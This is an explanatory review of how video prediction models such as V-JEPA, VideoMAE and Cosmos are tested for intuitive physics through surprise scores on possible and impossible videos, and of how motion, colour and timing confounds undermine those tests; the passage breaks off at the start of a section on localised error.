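# How video prediction models fail under occlusion, blurred boundaries and disrupted timing, and what the failures say about a learned model of physics

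## How video prediction models work and what a model of physics would be

A video prediction model is a neural network that learns from video by predicting parts of it. A training program hides some of a clip, or stops it early, and adjusts the network so that its output for the missing part comes closer to what the footage contained. Almost any video can be used for training because it needs no labels. Developers want these networks for robots and other machines that have to anticipate the results of their actions, and many call them world models. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned system whose internal representations capture reusable structure in the environment, in support of prediction, imagination or planning.

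Whether these networks have learned a model of physics is an open question. A network that correctly continues a video of a ball rolling behind a chair might hold some internal record of the ball, or it might have learned little more than what rooms with chairs usually look like. These possibilities are hard to tell apart on ordinary footage, so researchers hide the object, blur its outline or rearrange the frames. How to interpret the results depends on what input the network receives and what its training rewards.

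### From clip to prediction

Many of the experiments use V-JEPA (video joint-embedding predictive architecture), a family of models from Meta. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) trained the original model on clips of 16 frames spread over about three seconds.

The program starts by cutting each clip into tubelets. A tubelet is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels spanning two consecutive frames, which the network processes as one unit, called a token. A clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, gives T/2 × H/16 × W/16 tubelets. For example, a clip of 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels gives 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tubelets.

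The program then picks rectangular blocks at random, either eight that each cover 15% of the frame or two that each cover 70%, and masks those areas in every frame of the clip. On average, this hides about 90% of the clip. A mask that covers the same area in every frame is called a tube mask. The program removes the hidden tubelets from the input without replacing them, so the network receives a shorter list.

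The encoder, a transformer, turns each visible tubelet into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that can also reflect the other visible tubelets. A smaller transformer, the predictor, receives these vectors along with placeholders that mark the positions of the hidden tubelets, and outputs a vector for each placeholder. To grade the output, the program runs the complete clip through a second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, and keeps its vectors for the hidden positions. The quantity that training drives down is

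‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the hidden part, Δ gives the hidden positions, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is the target encoder. The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors. This is latent prediction, since the network predicts features rather than pixels.

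An encoder that gave the same vector for every input would minimise this loss, because every prediction would be correct, but the vectors would carry no information about the input. Bardes and colleagues guard against this by setting the target encoder's weights to a slow moving average of the encoder's weights, instead of training them directly. The targets therefore cannot simply shift towards whatever is easiest to predict.

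The paper also works out that, in the simplified case where a feature is a single number, an ideal predictor under this loss would output the median of the values the target could take, given the visible part. Suppose that, in a certain kind of visible scene, a hidden spot is empty in six training clips out of ten and contains a ball in the other four. If the feature has one value for "ball" and another for "empty", the median is the "empty" value, so the ideal predictor outputs that value and gives no sign that a ball was there in 40% of the clips. A model may therefore predict no ball even if it has learned quite well how often balls turn up there.

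V-JEPA's standard training does not involve forecasting, because the masked blocks run the full length of the clip and leave part of the picture visible at every moment, including the one being predicted. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) state in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that this training never includes predicting later frames from earlier ones, although their own tests require it. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), however, write in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* that V-JEPA masks a block of future patches and predicts them from earlier context, and they use this to explain a result about the direction of time. The description by Bardes and colleagues, who built the model, rules this out.

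*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept the masks and the loss but scaled the encoders to as many as a billion parameters and the training data to more than a million hours of video. It also added a separate predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, trained on top of the frozen encoder. Unlike the first predictor, this one takes a robot's actions as an extra input and predicts the next frame's features from past frames, so a finding about one predictor may not hold for the other. The latest version, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), extends the loss to the visible tubelets.

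### Pixels, captions and whole videos

*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to V-JEPA in procedure, but it is trained to reconstruct pixels. Like V-JEPA, it hides 90 to 95% of the tubelets and encodes the rest. A decoder then reconstructs the missing patches, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the reconstructed pixels and the real ones, after each patch is normalised. Several later experiments use VideoMAEv2, a larger successor that works the same way.

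The tube mask comes from this work, and the reason for it is worth knowing. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. If the program hid patches independently in each frame, most hidden patches would have an almost exact copy in the frame before or after, and the network could get by on copying. So Tong and colleagues make one random draw for each position in the picture and apply the result to every frame. The shortcut is gone, at least for things that barely move. But so is a kind of practice. Under a tube mask no spot is ever visible at one moment and hidden at the next, so the network never gets an exercise of the form "there was a cup here a second ago, so there is a cup here now". Objects can still move from a visible area into a hidden one. (Whether other masks would supply the missing practice is a question for the retraining experiments.)

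The argument for predicting features instead of pixels is that much of a video is noise. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field of grass, where a moving object's path is predictable but the exact position of each blade is not. A pixel loss penalizes errors in both, while an encoder trained with a feature loss can leave out the grass. But nothing in the feature loss distinguishes unimportant details like grass from important ones like small balls, so experiments are needed to find out which details the encoder keeps.

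Google's *VideoPrism* (Zhao, Gundavarapu and colleagues, 2024) learns from text as well as video. Its first stage trains a video encoder and a text encoder together on clips paired with captions or looser text, such as speech transcripts. This training is contrastive, meaning it pulls a clip's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of other clips' texts. Captions mostly describe how things look, and describe less of how they move, so a second stage trains on video alone. In this stage the network receives a masked clip and has to predict the embeddings that the first-stage encoder gives for the whole clip. Only the first stage is contrastive, although VideoPrism is often classed as a contrastive model. Because it learns partly from text, it is not strictly a video prediction model as defined here, and it appears in the experiments as a comparison.

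The remaining kind of training yields models that generate video a person can watch. NVIDIA's Cosmos includes two types of generator. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) defines a world foundation model as one that predicts the next observation from past observations and a "perturbation", which may be a robot's action or a line of text. In the autoregressive version, a separate network called a tokenizer first compresses the video eightfold in time and sixteenfold along each side of the picture, and turns it into integers from a vocabulary of 64,000. The model then learns to predict each integer from all the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. This trains the network to predict the future from the past, unlike the masking used in V-JEPA and VideoMAE.

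The diffusion version works on continuous vectors. In training, the program adds random noise to a real clip and the network learns to recover the clean one. To generate a clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt or some opening frames. Most of the video generators the public knows are diffusion models. The two approaches have begun to merge. *Cosmos 3* (2026), for example, combines autoregressive reasoning with diffusion-based generation in one architecture.

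### Surprise as a number

A network that predicts can be wrong, and the size of the error is something researchers can measure without any further training. They call it surprise. In its simplest form the surprise score is

S = d(p(context), target)

The context is the part of the video that the network receives, encoded as features. The predictor p outputs p(context), its prediction for the part that was left out. The target is the encoding of what the video showed there. The distance d is usually the L1 distance introduced above. If the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.5) and the target is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Real feature vectors have about a thousand entries per tubelet, and the program averages over all of them.

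*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) writes the same quantity more fully as S(x, a) = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x)). Here x is the video, f_C and f_T are the procedures that build the context and the target from it, and a is an optional action, for models such as V-JEPA 2-AC. Specifying f_C matters because some implementations encode the whole clip before selecting the context tubelets, which leaks information from the target into the context. Each model's scores are also in its own units, so a 0.5 from one model can't be compared with a 0.4 from another.

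To score a whole video, Garrido and colleagues slide a window along its frames. At each position, the model receives the first few frames and predicts the features of the rest of the window, which gives one score. They then take either the average or the maximum of these scores. The average suits a comparison between two nearly identical videos, because whatever makes the scene hard to predict is present in both and cancels out. The maximum suits a video with no partner, because it picks out the most unexpected moment. VideoMAEv2 predicts normalised pixels instead of features. For an autoregressive model, a natural equivalent is the improbability of the tokens that actually came next.

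The comparison of paired videos comes from a method in developmental psychology called violation of expectation. An infant watches a possible event and a matched impossible one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out or disappears. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, researchers take this as a sign that the infant expected the ball to exist while out of sight, an expectation known as object permanence. With a network, a higher S replaces the longer look. The word "surprise" also comes from this method and should not be taken too literally, because S measures how hard something was to predict, whatever the reason.

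### What would count as a model of physics

People who argue about whether a network "has a model of physics" often mean different things by the phrase. For example, a video might show a hand close over a coin, move to the left and open.

One claim is that physical information is *readable* from the features. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output. If a probe can be used to detect whether there is a coin in the closed hand from the features of those frames, the features contain that information. But because the probe is trained separately, it may rely on information that the network itself doesn't use.

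A stronger claim is that the network's predictions *use* the information. The test is whether the predictor outputs features of a palm with a coin or of an empty palm when the hand opens. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) is built on this difference between what the encoder holds and what the predictor does with it. The phrase "physical world model" should refer to this stronger claim, that the model has internal states that represent objects and their dynamics and uses them to predict what happens next.

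The most demanding claim is that these states work like a *physics engine*, the part of a video game that stores a position, a velocity and a few other numbers for every object and updates them all by the same rules. An engine would keep a compact record of the coin, update its position as the hand moves, and use the same rules for a ball in a cup. Joseph and colleagues predict that a network that works this way should compute acceleration from velocity, store motion as horizontal and vertical components in few dimensions, and reuse the same motion variables for different physical tasks. It should also give each object its own slot, so that the object's motion can be read from particular patches rather than from all of them. Some of these predictions matter more than others. A program that stored speed and direction instead of horizontal and vertical components would still be a physics engine,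 but one that kept separate motion variables for every task hardly would.

A network can satisfy the weaker claims and fail the stronger ones, and psychologists have long had the same argument about people. Joseph and colleagues trace the debate. In some accounts, such as that of Battaglia and colleagues from 2013, people run something like an approximate physics engine in their heads. In others, which go back at least to Siegler in 1976, people rely on rules and perceptual shortcuts specific to each kind of problem. Someone looking at a balance scale might imagine it tipping, or might just count the weights on each side, which gives the right answer as long as the weights hang equally far from the middle. Several reviews treat the two kinds of account as ends of a continuum. Since it is not settled whether people use a mental physics engine, a network's lack of one does not by itself mean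 that it falls short of human judgement.

Garrido and colleagues contrast structured models, in which programmers hand-code objects and their spatial relations, with generative models, which learn everything from pixels. They place V-JEPA between these extremes because it predicts abstract states, as a structured model does, but has to learn what those states are.

### Occlusion, boundaries and timing

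Shortcuts and physics engines give the same answers on easy scenes, just as counting weights is enough to solve an easy balance-scale problem. Their answers differ when the cue that the shortcut relies on is missing. Occlusion, blurred boundaries and disrupted timing each remove a different cue.

*Occlusion* hides an object or part of the view. In the simplest case, something in the scene, such as a screen or a closed box, hides the object. Alrasheed and colleagues instead alter the video by sweeping a grey square across the picture, freezing a run of frames, or setting random blocks to zero. Xie and Alanwar drop the tubelets along a ball's path from a chosen moment on and have the predictor fill them in. These tests are quite different, because the encoder processes a grey square as a picture of a grey square but receives no input from a dropped tubelet. If the ball appears in the prediction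 for the dropped region, the predictor must have carried it over from earlier frames.

*Blurred or distorted boundaries* leave the object in view but make its edges hard to locate. Motion blur smears the edges in one direction, pixelation replaces them with coarse squares, and elastic distortion bends them. Alrasheed and colleagues apply these together with snow, impulse noise (stray pixels forced to extreme values) and brightness changes. These last three mostly alter the surface of the picture and leave shapes in place. The distinction matters because solidity and contact depend on where one object stops and another begins.

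*Disrupted timing* alters the sequence of frames but leaves each image unchanged. Shuffling the frames destroys smooth motion, and repeating a single frame removes motion entirely. Reversing the frames keeps the motion smooth, and the result may still obey physical laws, as when a ball rolling left becomes a ball rolling right. Only for some events, such as a glass falling and shattering, does the reversed video show something that does not happen. A response to reversal is therefore evidence that the model registers direction, but this alone is not evidence that it has learned physics. With generators, researchers can also cut the footage off before the outcome and have the model generate the rest.

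## The surprise test on physically impossible videos

Psychologists developed the violation-of-expectation test to study what infants understand about objects without requiring them to search. Jean Piaget had investigated object permanence by watching infants look for hidden things. A nine-month-old can find a toy in one hiding place, but often searches there again after watching the experimenter move it to a second. Piaget concluded that infants of this age have only a fragile grasp of object permanence. But searching also takes planning and a coordinated reach, so an infant might know where the toy is and still fail to find it.

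From the 1980s, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and others measured how long infants looked at a scene. In one of Baillargeon's experiments, a screen swings like a drawbridge towards an object standing behind it. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes how infants as young as three and a half months looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the object. Many psychologists took results like this as evidence for core knowledge, the hypothesis that humans have innate or very early systems for reasoning about objects, space and number.

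Others objected that babies also look longer at things that are merely new. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, tested this with six-month-olds, who saw either a new object or an object that the experimenters had secretly switched for another. Looking time increased in both cases, so it could not distinguish a broken expectation from novelty, but how often the infants looked towards another person could. The dispute continues, and Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, call the processes behind longer looking "hotly debated". Researchers who run the test on a network face the same problem of separating a broken expectation from novelty.

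### One pair of videos

IntPhys, a test set by Riochet and colleagues, consists of short simulated videos of simple objects and screens. In one kind of pair, a ball rolls behind a screen in two otherwise identical videos and comes out again only in the physically possible one.

Garrido and colleagues ran the original V-JEPA on such pairs in early 2025. They kept every second frame and slid a window of 16 frames, a little over two seconds, along each video. While the ball rolls in and disappears, the two videos have identical pixels, so their surprise scores are identical too. When the window reaches the moment the ball is due to reappear, the context frames are still the same in both videos, so the predictor outputs the same vectors. Only the targets differ, with a ball beside the screen in one video and bare floor in the other. If the predicted vectors lie closer to the features of a ball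 than to those of floor, the impossible video gets the higher score, and the program picks it.

This works only if the window includes both a view of the ball and the moment of its return, because V-JEPA carries no information from one window to the next. Ordinary events can also raise the score. For example, the model can't predict a ball that enters from the side if the context ends before the ball appears. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues therefore tried several context lengths from each starting frame and kept the lowest score, which removes many of these spikes.

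Across 60 object permanence pairs, the impossible videos scored only slightly higher on average than the possible ones, at about 0.57 compared with 0.56. The mean gap within a pair was 0.0078, or roughly 1.4% of the score. Scores varied more than that between scenes, so a video's score is of little use unless it is compared with the score of the other video in its pair.

### What V-JEPA got right

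The main model was V-JEPA with its largest encoder, trained on about two million natural videos. Garrido and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the language models output text and have no comparable prediction error, the researchers showed them both videos and asked which was impossible. They also tested untrained networks with random weights. If an untrained network scores above 50%, something other than learned physics distinguishes the possible videos from the impossible ones.

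The surprise test used three sets of videos. The public development set of IntPhys has about 360 videos and covers object permanence, continuity (objects do not teleport) and shape constancy. GRASP, by Jassim and colleagues, has about 4,000 simulated videos covering ten properties, including gravity, support and collision. InfLevel, by Weihs and colleagues, has about 4,000 videos of real objects.

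V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel pairs. It was the only model that clearly beat the untrained networks on all three sets. VideoMAEv2 and the two language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini, scored only marginally higher than the untrained networks. Qwen2-VL gave the two videos in a pair nearly equal probabilities of being the impossible one. Gemini did not choose a video in 10 to 15% of cases, which counted as errors.

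The results for each property are more informative than the often-quoted 98%. To get them, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on HowTo100M, a collection of tutorial videos, and compared them with 20 untrained networks.

| Test set | Property | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
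| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA did not significantly outperform the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. It generally did well when an object vanished, jumped or changed shape, and poorly when the outcome depended on contact between objects.

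V-JEPA's short window partly explains its failures on InfLevel. A video might first show whether a cup has a bottom and only later show something being dropped into it, and the window is too short to hold both events. Garrido and colleagues tried relabelling the videos as if every cup had a bottom, so that the first event no longer mattered. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but the untrained networks' accuracy did too, which means the relabelled test can be passed without any knowledge of cups.

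The untrained networks also show that some GRASP pairs can be told apart without any knowledge of physics. GRASP was designed for judging single videos, and the videos in its pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics. The effect is small, with random weights scoring 58.4% on support, but it makes a GRASP score in the low sixties weaker evidence of learned physics than it seems.

The ranking of properties on GRASP also changes too much between set-ups to be a reliable guide yet to what the network has learned. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave each model its best accuracy on each property, although they report that a fixed context of two frames lowers V-JEPA's accuracy only slightly. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used a fixed two-frame context on 2,048 GRASP pairs and got an average of only 50.7% over eight properties from an unmodified V-JEPA, but 82.4% on solidity, one of the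 failures in the earlier experiment. The context may not explain all of the difference, since *Time-JEPA* computes the error on what it calls hierarchical features. IntPhys scores are steadier, though they too depend somewhat on the scoring rule. Xie and Alanwar got 84.2% from V-JEPA 2 with a fixed context, against a published best of 87.2%.

### Pairs, single videos and people

IntPhys also has a private test set with 3,600 videos for each property, and scores from people Riochet and colleagues recruited online. On pairs, the large V-JEPA made almost no errors. Its error rate for object permanence was 0.28%, compared with 12.5% for people, which is superhuman performance on a narrow task.

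Judging a video on its own is much harder than comparing it with its partner. Garrido and colleagues scored each video by its maximum surprise and measured error on a scale from 0% for perfect separation to 50% for guessing. On object permanence, the large V-JEPA had an error of 19.2%, and people had 24%. The smaller V-JEPA had an error of 40%, though it had made only 1.4% errors on pairs.

The large model made most of its errors when a screen hid the impossible event. Its error for object permanence was 8% when the event was visible and 28.1% when it was hidden. For continuity, the figures were 7.8% and 43.9%, and the second is close to guessing. People had the same weakness, with an error of 47% for hidden violations of continuity. The model's weakness deserves more attention than the 98% does, because a model can be almost perfect at choosing between two nearly identical videos and still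 have a surprise score that hardly separates possible from impossible when it gets one video at a time.

### Changing the mask, the data and the size

Garrido and colleagues then retrained V-JEPA with one ingredient changed at a time.

They first varied the mask. The standard mask does not train the model to forecast, so they added a version that also hides the last quarter of each clip. This version seemed to do slightly worse, though the added training in forecasting should have helped. Hiding 90% of the patches at random lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5 points, although the same change lowers V-JEPA's score on ordinary video classification by about 20 points.

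The source of the videos mattered more. Of the three collections in the original mix, HowTo100M gave the best results when used alone. Kinetics 710, which shows activities such as basketball, gave results above chance. Results from Something-Something-v2 were close to chance, which is odd because it shows people throwing, covering and uncovering things. Its size can't be the whole explanation, because it has some 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, and V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property after training on just 128 hours of HowTo100M. The network went through those 128 hours many times, since Garrido and colleagues fixed the total amount of training at the equivalent of 30 years of video. Keeping a few whole videos also worked better than keeping a short piece of every video.

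Larger encoders did better, but a model with 115 million parameters still scored above 85%.

Garrido and colleagues concluded that predicting in a learned feature space is enough for an understanding of intuitive physics to emerge, and that a network does not need hardwired core knowledge to acquire it. They acknowledged that V-JEPA scored close to chance on interactions between objects, perhaps because such events are rare in the training videos. They also acknowledged that it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and that it predicts as an observer and cannot take actions into account. They added that the poor results of pixel prediction and language models do not show that those approaches cannot work. VideoMAEv2 differed from V-JEPA in training data as well as objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting features.

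### IntPhys 2

A few months later, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) at Meta published a harder test, *IntPhys 2*. They described the original IntPhys as saturated and built the replacement around four conditions: permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), spatio-temporal continuity and solidity.

The set has 1,416 videos of around ten seconds, rendered in the game software Unreal Engine. Sixty are for calibration, 1,012 form the main set and 344 form a held-out set whose answers Meta keeps private. The videos come in groups of four, each made up of two pairs. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path that is blocked by a brick obstacle in one pair and clear in the other. The ball should hit the obstacle and change course in the first pair, and roll straight on in the second. Each pair shows both endings, so each ending is possible in one pair and impossible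 in the other. A network that simply finds one ending harder to predict will therefore get one pair right and the other wrong.

For the human scores, three people rated each video for plausibility, one video at a time, and the majority rating counted. Bordes and colleagues ran most of the networks about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each. On the held-out set, they ran each network once.

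| Model | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's near-perfect score fell almost to chance. V-JEPA 2 did best among the predictors, but its held-out score works out to 97 of 172 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well between 5 and 6% of the time. If anything, the comparison with people favors the predictors, because they could compare two videos.

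The IntPhys results also make it harder to maintain Garrido and colleagues' suggestion that latent prediction is the key ingredient. Cosmos scored 85.4%, within two points of V-JEPA 2, although Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor because its tokens come from a network built for generating pictures. This score doesn't contradict Garrido and colleagues' other claim, that latent prediction is sufficient.

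Several things make IntPhys 2 harder, and the experiment does not fully separate their effects. Every scene involves occlusion, and objects stay out of sight for longer than in the earlier sets. The camera moves in many scenes, so an object may also disappear when the camera turns away. The lighting, shadows and backgrounds are realistic. Bordes and colleagues single out memory as a difficulty. A network that takes 16 frames can spread them over the whole ten seconds, but at fewer than two frames per second it loses the smooth motion of its training videos. If the frames are close enough together to keep that motion, they no longer cover the start of the event.

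Camera movement is probably not the main cause of the near-chance scores, since the networks stayed near chance with a fixed camera and both versions of V-JEPA did somewhat better when the camera moved. V-JEPA 2 reached 75% on continuity with a moving camera, though Bordes and colleagues warn that the subsets are small and the results volatile. They also acknowledge that the scenes are synthetic, that four principles are a small part of physics, and that people can watch a full video while the models get a sample of its frames.

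### Scores since then

The highest published score on the main set of IntPhys 2 comes from a method that does no video prediction. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) passes each frame separately through four encoders, none trained on video. The features of successive frames trace a path, and the method measures how jerky it is, for example how sharply it turns or how much its speed varies. The video with the jerkier path counts as the impossible one. The single encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7%, a little above V-JEPA 2. A majority vote scored 77.5%, and a rule that takes the most confident encoder's answer scored 93.3%.

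The 93.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the single-encoder scores. Four independent random guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right, include at least one correct answer 93.75% of the time. Counting a pair as solved whenever any of the four encoders was right would therefore give about 93.3% even if they were all guessing. The paper describes a different rule, but the single-encoder scores are safer to compare with V-JEPA 2's. Internò and colleagues do not claim that the encoders represent physics. Their measures give the same value when a video runs backwards, so they can't detect the direction in which events happen.

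Other groups trained probes on labelled examples from IntPhys 2, which is an easier task than scoring surprise with no training. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos ranked above both impossible ones, which random ranking would achieve one time in six. Their strongest type of probe reached 73.9% on the original VideoMAE, 66.0% on V-JEPA 2 and 58.8% on VideoMAEv2. V-JEPA 2 is ahead of VideoMAEv2 here, as it is on the surprise test. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) scored its probes one video at a time and found that every model scored between roughly 55 and 68%.

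Language models that take video as input can fail in a different way, by calling nearly every video possible. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one open model, InternVL2.5, was right about 93.5% of the possible videos and 6.9% of the impossible ones, for a total of 50.2% on the main set. Extra training on matched pairs removed most of this bias but raised the total only to 51.1%.

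Garrido and colleagues had suggested training on video similar to what infants see. Su and colleagues did this in their opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), using recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. The resulting V-JEPA had only limited success on IntPhys 2. They conclude that visual data alone may not be enough, but the result could have other explanations, since the recordings came to only about 472 hours and V-JEPA models with far more training also do badly on this test. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) question the measurement itself. They found that the score for a whole video can pick out the impossible event even when the error at the place where the violation occurs is lower for the impossible event than for the possible one.

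## What the surprise score measures besides physics

Fast motion, an unusual colour or a detail that the encoder represents poorly can raise the surprise score, as an impossible event can. Pairing videos removes only the causes that both videos share. Researchers can look for the remaining causes by changing the physics of a scene while keeping the motion the same, or by changing its appearance while keeping the physics the same. Hristov and colleagues did both in November 2026.

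### A ball above a platform or a gap

Their main experiment uses simulated videos of a ball dropping towards a small platform, which is solid in half of the videos and has a gap in the middle in the other half. The ball either stops at the height of the platform or continues to a lower surface. Stopping is impossible over the gap because the ball would hang in the air, and continuing is impossible when the platform is solid because the ball would pass through it. The ball follows the same two paths in both settings, so only the platform determines which ending is possible.

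Hristov and colleagues rendered 256 versions of the scene with different ball sizes, positions, colours and cameras. The largest V-JEPA 2 model received the first second of each video and predicted the features of the next three seconds. In each setting, the two endings share that first second, so only the targets differ. If the model has learned that platforms hold things up, its error should be higher when the ball falls on the solid platform and when it stops over the gap.

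The stopping ball had the higher average error in both settings, so the impossible videos scored 0.0069 higher than the possible ones over the gap but 0.0067 lower on the solid platform.

A little algebra separates the two effects. Suppose that stopping adds an amount t to the error whatever the platform looks like, and that breaking a law of physics adds an amount v. Then

t + v = 0.0069 over the gap

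v − t = −0.0067 on the solid platform

and so t is about 0.0068 and v about 0.0001. Each measured difference is uncertain by about 0.0007, which makes v indistinguishable from zero. In a version of the videos with all colours shifted 30 degrees around the colour wheel, v comes out at −0.0002. The algebra assumes that the effects simply add up and that the two settings are otherwise alike, which isn't quite true, because shadows and occlusion differ between them. Still, the proportions are striking. Nearly all of the difference in error comes from what the ball did, and almost none from whether it could have done it.

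Hristov and colleagues also tested how well the score works as a detector of impossible clips. They fitted one threshold on 24 other versions of the scene and classified every clip that scored at or above it as impossible. A false alarm is a possible clip that reaches the threshold, and a miss is an impossible clip that stays below it.

| Setting | Possible ending | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) | Accuracy (%) |
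|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Ball stops | 100.0 | 45.7 | 27.1 |
| Gap | Ball falls | 37.9 | 0.8 | 80.7 |
| Average | – | 68.9 | 23.2 | 53.9 |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of possible clips and the share of impossible clips that the rule classifies correctly. On the solid platform, the rule correctly classifies 0% of possible clips and 54.3% of impossible clips, for an accuracy of 27.1%. Over the gap, the shares are 62.1% and 99.2%, for an accuracy of 80.7%. The mean accuracy across the two settings is 53.9%.

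The surprise scores depend consistently on the ball's motion, which happens to give the right answer in one setting and the wrong answer in the other. This is why the overall result, 53.9%, is close to chance even though the model isn't guessing. Guessing would give about 50% in each setting. The difference between settings isn't caused by the choice of threshold, because it also appears when clips are compared directly. If one draws an impossible clip and a possible clip at random from the same setting, the impossible one has the higher score 88% of the time over the gap and 8% of the time on the solid platform.

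The experiment shows how much a test's result depends on which endings the test contains. If it had contained only gaps, V-JEPA 2 would have seemed to understand that balls need something to rest on. The experiment covers only one kind of simulated scene, though, and doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 knows nothing about support. The original V-JEPA's 98.1% on support in GRASP would need the same kind of check before it could count as knowledge of support. IntPhys 2 has such a check built in, which may partly explain its low scores.

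### Still frames and changed colours

Other controls leave the events alone and change the footage. In one, Hristov and colleagues took 192 simulated videos from Physion++, a test set that includes collisions and toppling dominoes, and cut them into windows of 16 frames. They then made three frozen versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. A smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error on the frozen versions than on the originals, even though nothing moves in them. In a typical video, about 84% of the windows scored no higher than the average of their frozen versions.

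Freezing can itself create an impossible event, for example by leaving a falling object in mid-air, but an earlier trial on ten videos suggests that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Six of those videos contained a high-scoring stretch in which almost nothing moved, with an average pixel change below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 255. Repeating the first frame of such a stretch makes no difference that a person could notice, yet it raised the error by 0.035 on average, or almost 6%. That increase is hard to explain as a violation of a physical expectation. Across the ten videos, the error also tended to rise with the amount of change between frames, with a correlation of about 0.6.

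These scores come from one of the implementations that encode the whole clip first and so leak information from the target. A procedure that encodes only the context might score frozen frames differently.

The same model's error fell slightly when the hue of an entire clip was shifted (a drop of 0.0031) or the clip was darkened by a fifth (a drop of 0.0027), although neither change affects what happens in the scene. When only the last four frames were changed, the average effect was too uncertain to show whether error rose or fell. This is odd, because an object that suddenly changes colour does break an expectation.

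Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues reported a cleaner separation between physics and appearance in *LeWorldModel* (2026). Their small model, which has the same name, predicts the features of the next frames from past frames and an action. When an object jumped to a random place, the model's prediction error spiked in all three simulated environments. When an object suddenly changed colour, the error rose less, and the rise was not statistically significant.

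Hristov and colleagues tested this model again with colour changes and action changes that altered the pixels by similar amounts. Supplying the wrong action for the same footage raised the error, so the model does use the action. But in a task where a blue agent pushes a grey block, changing the hue raised the error more than reversing the action did. The same was true of two other action-conditioned models. In one of them, DINO-WM, the error rose by an average of 0.050 when the hue changed and 0.003 when the action was reversed.

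Equal changes in pixels need not be equally predictable, so we can't use this comparison to rank colour above physics in general. Colour is also useful in this task because it distinguishes the agent from the block. When the experimenters painted the block in the agent's blue, the error was higher in 233 of 256 episodes than when they used an orange that differed just as much from the block's original colour. Relying on colour to tell objects apart may be sensible for pushing blocks, but it makes the model's error a poor measure of physical surprise.

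V-JEPA 2's features may still contain physical information. Hristov and colleagues trained a linear probe on them to sort IntPhys 2 videos into possible and impossible, and it reached 57.9% accuracy on new scenes. The same kind of probe reached 49.2% on VideoMAEv2 and 50.0% on simple statistics of colour and motion. The margin is modest, and accuracy falls to 54.8% with unaltered clips alone. By comparison, a probe on V-JEPA 2 was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of four colour and brightness treatments a clip had received.

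The distances between features help explain why so little of this reaches the score. In the encoder's final layer, the features of a possible video and its impossible partner differ by about 2% of the typical distance between two unrelated videos. Rotating a video's hue by 90 degrees moves its features by about 8% of that distance, or about four times as much. The final layer is still less sensitive to colour than the first, where the same rotation produces a shift of 57%.

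### Error in the wrong place

All of the scores so far average the error over the whole picture and a stretch of time, so they don't show where it occurred. Xu and Cai, also in November 2026, marked when the two videos in a pair begin to differ and which tubelets contain the difference. They could then compare the usual global result with a local one that counts only the error in those tubelets.

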